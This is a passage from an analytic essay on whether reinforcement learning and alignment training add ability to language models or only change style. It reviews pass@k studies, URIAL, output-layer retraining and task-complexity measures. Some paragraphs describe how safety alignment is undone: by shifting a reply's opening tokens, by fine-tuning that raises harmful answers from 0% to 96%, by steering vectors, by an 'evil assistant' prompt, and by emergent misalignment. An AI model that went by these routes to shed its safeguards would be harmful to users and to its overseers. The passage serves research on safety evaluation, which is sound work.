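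For example, suppose a base model solves problems A and B in 5% of attempts each. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% and lowers it on B to zero. The average success rate on a first attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. In the researchers' own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%,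 while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

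They also argue that the trained models' solutions were already likely under the base model. The base model had low perplexity on the trained model's solutions, meaning that it predicted their tokens well on average. They tested this on only two problems.

An average over tokens can also hide a few important choices. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains three tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9. This raises the perplexity by only about 2%, but makes the base model more than 700 million times less likely to write the solution. The pass@k finding is therefore better evidence than the perplexity finding.

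A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, by training on its solutions, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new patterns of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning they tested mostly made existing ones more likely.

### Sampling the base model differently

If reinforcement learning only makes good solutions more likely, better sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tested this without training or reward. Their method is designed to choose a whole answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the answer's probability under the base model and α is greater than 1.

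Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power has a different effect from raising each token's probability to that power. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. Six equally likely answers start with X, each with an overall probability of 0.1, but only one starts with Y. Raising the token probabilities to the fourth power makes the model choose X 84% of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power makes it choose Y 98% of the time, because the answer that starts with Y is four times as likely as any other.

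Calculating these probabilities exactly would mean considering every possible answer. Karan and Du instead rewrite parts of an answer repeatedly and accept or reject each change according to its likelihood. With this method, the base model did about as well on first attempts as a model trained by a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes better. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, describes the method as favouring tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many mediocre ones.

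The method did less well in a later test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. On 30 problems from 2025, the model solved 13.75% with the method and 13.33% when it always chose the most probable token. On 90 earlier problems, the figures were 10.00% and 11.11%. The method also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. These results fit the paper's view that reinforcement learning adds a few decisions that the base model would not make, but they come from one small model with limited room for long answers.

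### Longer training and newer evidence

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. ProRL, a reply cited in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), argues that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

In standard reinforcement learning, a model learns little from very hard problems. Many methods compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If every answer fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and eight answers per group, every answer fails in more than 99% of groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can take the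 model beyond what its base model can do.

Several papers from 2026 examine which problems a model gains or loses the ability to solve, not only the total number it can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model failed to solve in 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during ordinary training, but the model increasingly lost others. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the total above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

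This is good evidence that a falling total can hide real gains. It is less clear that the gained problems were beyond the base model. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Running the base model again would probably have solved some of these problems.

The gains and losses can be nearly equal. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with a standard method could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. If no correct solution to such a problem appears early in training, the model can settle on a wrong approach and stop producing the correct one.

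The share of problems a model can solve over many attempts can also rise with training. Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of training in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. On GSM8K, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that the knowledge was already in the base model. That is reasonable for the initial 94.5%, but it doesn't explain the increase.

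Bangera and Gupta also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's activations. These worked about equally well at every stage, so training did not seem to give the model a clearer internal representation of mistakes. Its reasoning could still have improved in ways these classifiers would not detect.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the reinforcement learning in these studies mostly made existing solutions more reliable, and also made some problems solvable that had been out of practical reach. It does not show that reinforcement learning in general is limited to these effects.

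None of these studies directly shows whether a very small update adds ability. Yue and colleagues tested models from large training runs, and Bangera and Gupta followed an ordinary run. Morris and colleagues trained very small updates but report accuracy, not success over many attempts. Measuring pass@k for a 13-parameter update would show whether it lets the model solve new problems or only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

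The small size of an update shows that nearly all the information needed for the task came from the base model, but the base model may still have lacked the ability. Similarly, correcting one character can make a broken program work. Almost all of the working program was already there, but the broken version may have failed on every input, however many times someone ran it.

### What a small file does not limit

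If training changes only a single 16-bit number, an evaluator could in principle test the safety of every possible resulting model, because the number has at most 65,536 values. Testing every model is impossible with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues found that training one number raised GSM8K accuracy by four or five points.

An evaluator can still apply the counting argument to harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer with probability p has a chance of at most exp(−np) of giving none on n independent prompts. Adding up these chances over the list of possible models shows that, with probability at least 1 − d, any model with no harmful answers in the test has

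p ≤ (B ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n

With 208 bits, 7,500 prompts and d = 0.05, the rate of harmful answers is below 2%. Guaranteeing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would require about 1.5 million prompts. The prompts must also come from the same distribution as those the model receives in use, and an attacker can easily change the distribution in use.

The number of bits in an update does not limit how far the updated model departs from the original. A single bit could encode the choice between the base model and a completely different one. In TinyLoRA, a 16-bit number can be close to zero or large enough to make the model incoherent, and because many matrices can share it, one number can change the whole network. Even without such extreme values, a rank-1 LoRA update was enough to cause emergent misalignment. To limit the size of the change, a developer would have to measure it separately, for example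 by the KL divergence between the two models' outputs on a wide range of prompts.

The number of bits also doesn't limit how serious a harmful answer can be. The guarantee for a 208-bit update would be the same whether the 2% of harmful answers were insults or working instructions for a weapon.

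## Does alignment training only change style?

The idea that alignment training is superficial became popular after *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They were testing the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

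### The early evidence

Zhou and colleagues took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves, keeping the questions varied and the style of the answers uniform. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a same-sized model trained on 52,000 examples.

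The results on safety were weaker. Only 13 of the training examples showed how to handle harmful requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It seems to have learned how to word a refusal, but not how to tell reliably when one is needed.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further by leaving the weights unchanged. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three example answers before the user's question, 1,011 tokens in all. The examples are written in the style of a polite assistant, with numbered points and a friendly summary. OpenAI's models scored the answers to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5. The base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. With the prompt, the base version of Llama 2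 70B also scored slightly higher than its fine-tuned version, but the base version of Llama 2 7B did not.

Lin and colleagues also compared base and aligned models one token at a time. They had the aligned model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token when given the same text up to that point. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the aligned model's tokens first. Only about 5 to 7% were outside its top three, and these were often words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The differences shrank as the answer went on.

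These percentages probably understate the change. At every position, the model was continuing the aligned model's text, so the comparison doesn't show what the base model would have written by itself. If an answer begins with "Sorry, I", both models are likely to continue with a refusal, even if the base model would have begun with "Sure". Classing "cannot" as a stylistic word is also questionable, since it can determine whether the user gets any help.

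### How far the prompt's success extends

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested the same prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which a judge scores the answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10. The table shows five of their nine comparisons.

| Base model | First question, URIAL | First question, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
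|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt did as well as fine-tuning on first questions for only two of the nine models, both of which Lin and colleagues had studied. It did worse on follow-ups for all nine, partly because it contained no example of a follow-up. Adding two-turn examples raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B to as much as 6.71, still a point below the fine-tuned model.

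Some of the improvement credited to the prompt came from Lin and colleagues always choosing the most probable token and penalising repetition. With these settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The fine-tuned model did well under nearly all settings.

Zhao and colleagues also kept the example answers but matched each one with the wrong question. With six examples, this lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 7.81 to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it got with no examples. The example answers were as polite and well organised as before, so the model must pick up more than tone and layout from such a prompt, including whether an answer should address the question.

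### Four meanings of "superficial"

Researchers now use the word "superficial" for at least four different claims:

- Alignment training changes only the form of answers, such as tone and layout.
- It adds little information to the model.
- It changes only the first few tokens of an answer.
- Further training easily undoes it.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Writing in a cipher changes only the form of an answer, but Riché and colleagues could not get their base model to do it with any prompt they tried, so the model had to learn the cipher in training. Conversely, one bit can specify that a model should reverse all its yes-or-no answers, which changes more than style. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) nevertheless lists the concentration of changes in early tokens as consistent with the view that alignment mainly alters style.

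*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the first few output tokens to produce a basic refusal. In the models tested, aligned and unaligned versions differed most in these first tokens. Making an unaligned model more likely to open with a refusal made it about as safe as an aligned one. However, anything that makes the aligned model open differently can lead to a harmful answer.

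This is a serious flaw in the training, but the change is still more than stylistic, because the opening words determine whether a user receives a refusal or instructions for making a weapon.

The pattern also depends on the training method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before committing to a decision. Safety training changed the model's output throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and the difference then faded.

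### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They defined superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling its choice of tokens, without changing how its internal layers relate one token to another. To isolate it, they kept the whole base model fixed except for the output matrix W, which turns the final vector h into a score for every token. They trained an addition ΔW so that the probabilities

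softmax((W + ΔW)h)

came as close as possible, in KL divergence, to those of the aligned model on the same text. They copied the aligned model's probabilities, as in distillation, because training on outside answers might have introduced knowledge that the aligned model lacked.

Each cell of the table gives results for the base model, the base model with a retrained output layer, and the aligned model, in that order.

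| Model | Harmful answers | School mathematics | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66%, 0%, 0% | 3.7%, 14.0%, 23.0% | 34%, 66%, 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80%, 0%, 0% | 6.6%, 22.6%, 32.4% | 23%, 55%, 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 92%, 12%, 6% | 22.4%, 27.7%, 44.0% | 33%, 64%, 75% |
| Qwen 3B | 29%, 0%, 0% | 63.8%, 67.0%, 72.3% | 40%, 65%, 74% |

The output layer recovered nearly all of the safety gain and, in a separate test, eliminated toxic answers. It recovered 67 to 94% of the gain in truthfulness, but only 25 to 62% of the gain in mathematics. By comparison, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on LIMA's 1,000 examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 66% to 84%. Learning the format of a helpful answer may have made the model more likely to comply with any request.

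Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely, but not entirely, superficial. This conclusion depends on their definition, which counts a change as superficial if it can be made in the output layer alone. Such a change can affect much more than style. For example, swapping the rows of the output matrix W for "yes" and "no" would reverse the model's answer to every yes-or-no question while leaving its internal layers unchanged. The output matrix of Llama 2 7B also has about 131 million entries, enough to allow many changes of substance.

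The remaining gap in mathematics doesn't prove that alignment training added ability either. Changing the internal layers may have brought out an ability the base model already had, which changing the output layer alone couldn't do.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to separate style from ability. The task is to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it wrote out the steps and multiplied each price by the number of dozens, but added the results incorrectly and answered $894. The aligned model gave the correct answer, $694. Writing out the steps is a matter of format, yet it led the model to use the right method. The aligned model's correct total depended on a single token, a 6 where the base model's first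 choice was an 8. The kind of count that Lin and colleagues made would give that token no more weight than a changed "However".

The zeros in the safety result also come from narrow tests. Chen and colleagues trained the output layer on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing, and used only 100 questions to test harmful requests.

They then showed that further training can easily remove safety. Fine-tuning the aligned Llama 2 7B on examples that shifted its identity raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%, while its score on the MMLU knowledge test stayed at about 46.5%. They had also stored the effect of alignment in a separate linear correction to the token scores. Adding this correction to the damaged model lowered the rate of harmful answers to 8%, whereas the URIAL prompt lowered it only to 93%.

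The safety training was fragile and easy to restore. But the fine-tuning turned a model that refused harmful requests into one that nearly always complied, with almost no change in what it knew. Because this changed what the model does for its users, "style" describes the change poorly.

### Two objections to the hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, dispute the idea that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task. If b is 4, for instance, sixteen times as many examples double the score. This growth must eventually stop because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but scores had not levelled off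 after a few hundred examples.

They then had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Formatting mistakes fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. This fits their view that reasoning takes longer to learn than format. But the later examples could have made existing reasoning more reliable rather than taught new reasoning.

Their most useful result is that preference ratings can reward a chatty style over a correct answer. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The general version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the general version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on the questions that needed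 several steps. This result weakens the early evidence, because LIMA's main results were also based on preferences.

Lambert (2025) objects in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the hypothesis describes the light fine-tuning that academics were studying in 2023. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train base models to reason at length, and the resulting models score higher on a wide range of tests. This training takes a growing share of computing power, and Lambert expects the share to keep rising. For DeepSeek R1 it used 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million that pretraining took.

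However, computing power is an indirect measure of how much training changes a model. A long search can end in a small update, especially when the only reward is for whether each answer is right or wrong. The gains on other tests are better evidence, but they don't show whether training added ability or made existing ability more reliable.

Lambert doesn't completely reject the hypothesis. He has described post-training as mostly drawing out the base model's potential, and he thinks this view is likely to remain correct for lighter training. He also objects to treating style as unimportant, because how a model presents information is part of its value to the reader.

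### Measuring superficiality in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the argument with a definition. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

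Suppose a 4,000-bit program raises a model's score on some test to 70%, and the shortest known program that raises it to 80% is 8 million bits long. The complexity is then at most 4,000 bits for a score of 70% and at most 8 million bits for 80%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a relatively short program can take the pretrained model to a relatively high score. The program can contain a prompt, a small set of training examples, or the weights of an adapter such as LoRA, so three familiar arguments for the hypothesis can be compared by program length. They use the model itself to compress any text in the program. They also count the length of the Python script, but not the libraries it uses or the work of finding the program.

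The shortest programs were surprisingly effective. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The scripts for the prompting methods take up 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, the compressed prompt took up only about 650 bits. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

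Higher scores required much longer programs. The pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, reached its highest GSM8K score (58.4%) only with a program of around 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes), about the size of a complete copy of its weights.

All these lengths are upper bounds, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. The bound for SmolLM3 is probably very loose. The compressed training set is only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so if the training run is reproducible, a program that stores the data and repeats the run would reach the same score with less than a thousandth of the length.

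Post-training greatly shortened the programs needed. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, but programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained version's score. SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making accessible what the model learned in pretraining. They acknowledge that the results could also be because both models' post-training included training data for these tests.

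The short programs for a post-trained model also don't measure how much post-training added. If post-training stores a task's solution in the weights, the program that uses it can be very short, whether or not the solution was new.

### Replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues, and Lambert, by making the target score part of the claim. A model can reach a high score with little information and still need far more to reach its best. For example, a program of about 151 kilobytes took Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs barely improved on this. This is a fair reply to the objection that the hypothesis fails because scores keep rising. But it gives up part of the original claim, since Zhou and colleagues had inferred that a small set of examples would be sufficient. The new version is also hard to refute, because it sets no limit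 on "relatively short" or "relatively high".

They reply to Chen and colleagues that training only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so a gap that remains after such training doesn't show that a task needs much information. They also see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can extract. This is a convincing criticism of the output-layer test, and the example of the swapped "yes" and "no" supports it from the other direction.

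The larger change is that their definition no longer mentions style. A program that made a model hide security flaws in the code it writes would count as a superficial adaptation if it was short enough. The measurements support the claim that adapting a model can take little information, but they don't test whether alignment training changes only style.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying the same measure to unsafe tasks, by asking how much shorter the program needed for a task becomes with access to a model. A 4,000-bit program that gets dangerous instructions out of a model proves that they are easy to reach, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are hard to reach, because known programs only give an upper bound on the length needed.

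### The argument from equivalence

The correspondences between prompts, vectors and weight updates suggest another argument for the hypothesis:

1. A prompt reproduces the effect of alignment training.
2. A prompt adds no knowledge or ability to the model.
3. So alignment training only changes style.

Whether a prompt reproduces the effect of alignment training depends on the kind of match required. Dherin and colleagues can replace any prompt with a weight patch that they recompute for each token, which gives an exact pointwise match. This works equally well for a prompt about tone and a prompt containing this morning's news, so the existence of such a patch doesn't show whether a change is stylistic.

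A match in test scores is more informative because one fixed prompt has to work for many questions, but the match may hold only for that test. URIAL matched fine-tuning on the instructions Lin and colleagues chose but fell behind on follow-up questions. Differences on rare inputs, which attackers look for, are even harder to detect. If a prompted model and an aligned model differ in an important way on one input in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the difference.

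Prompts can also add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. The table shows accuracy on questions that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. In the last two rows, the prompt included a description of the event.

| Description in prompt | Base model | Fine-tuned on multi-step questions |
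|---|---|---|
| No | 12% | 27% |
| Yes, direct questions | 49% | 86% |
| Yes, further step needed | 34% | 71% |

For comparison, the middle row gives results for direct questions about the event itself. Without the description, the two models answered 8% and 32% of those questions.

The prompt supplied knowledge that the models lacked. The fine-tuning data contained no news from after the cutoff date, but training on it made the model much better at using the news in its prompt. Format explains only part of this improvement, because a model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples scored 48% on the questions that needed a further step. The training therefore improved the model's reasoning about facts it got from the prompt, which is nearly the opposite of the argument's assumption.

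The argument is stronger for a prompt like URIAL, whose examples cover topics like renewable energy and contain little information useful for most other questions. If such a prompt matches fine-tuning on a broad test, the base model probably already had the knowledge and ability the test required. That supports the hypothesis's claim about pretraining, at least for the inputs tested.

Even if alignment training adds no knowledge, it may change more than style, because a model's behaviour also depends on its goals, its persona and its willingness to refuse. Suppose two models both know that a drug is dangerous with alcohol, and both answer a question about it in the same friendly tone and layout, but only one includes a warning. The model that omits the warning is unsafe to use, even though its knowledge and style match the other's.

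Changes of this kind can take very few bits to specify. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is only a few words long. Cao and colleagues made models comply with many more harmful requests by adding constant vectors to a few layers. So even if a short prompt or a single vector reproduces the effect of training, the training may still have profoundly changed what the model does.

### What an "only style" claim would have to show

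Researchers who claim that some alignment training only changes style should specify the intervention they think reproduces its effect, such as one particular prompt without relevant facts, or one vector for each layer. They should fix the intervention before testing and use it for every input. They also need a reason to think that it can only change style. Using a persona prompt or changing only the output layer doesn't provide that reason.

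One possible test would give a separate editor, human or machine, the base model's answer without the question. The editor could change the wording, order and layout, but not the facts, conclusions or decisions. If the edited answers agreed with the aligned model's about what is true, what to refuse and what to do, that would be direct evidence that the training changed only style. Base models often fail to answer at all, so researchers might first need a prompt to get an answer, and they would have to check that the prompt wasn't itself aligning the answers.

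Anyone making this claim should also state how much error they allow. Counting the answers that differ in substance would measure that error better than comparing average scores. If a fixed intervention produced no such differences on about 30,000 independent inputs, researchers could be 95% confident that it changes the substance of fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers for inputs of that kind.

That guarantee wouldn't extend to other kinds of input, so the test has to include long conversations, other languages, tasks in which the model takes actions, and deliberate attacks. It also has to include requests unrelated to the training task, because a comparison limited to programming would miss the emergent misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause.
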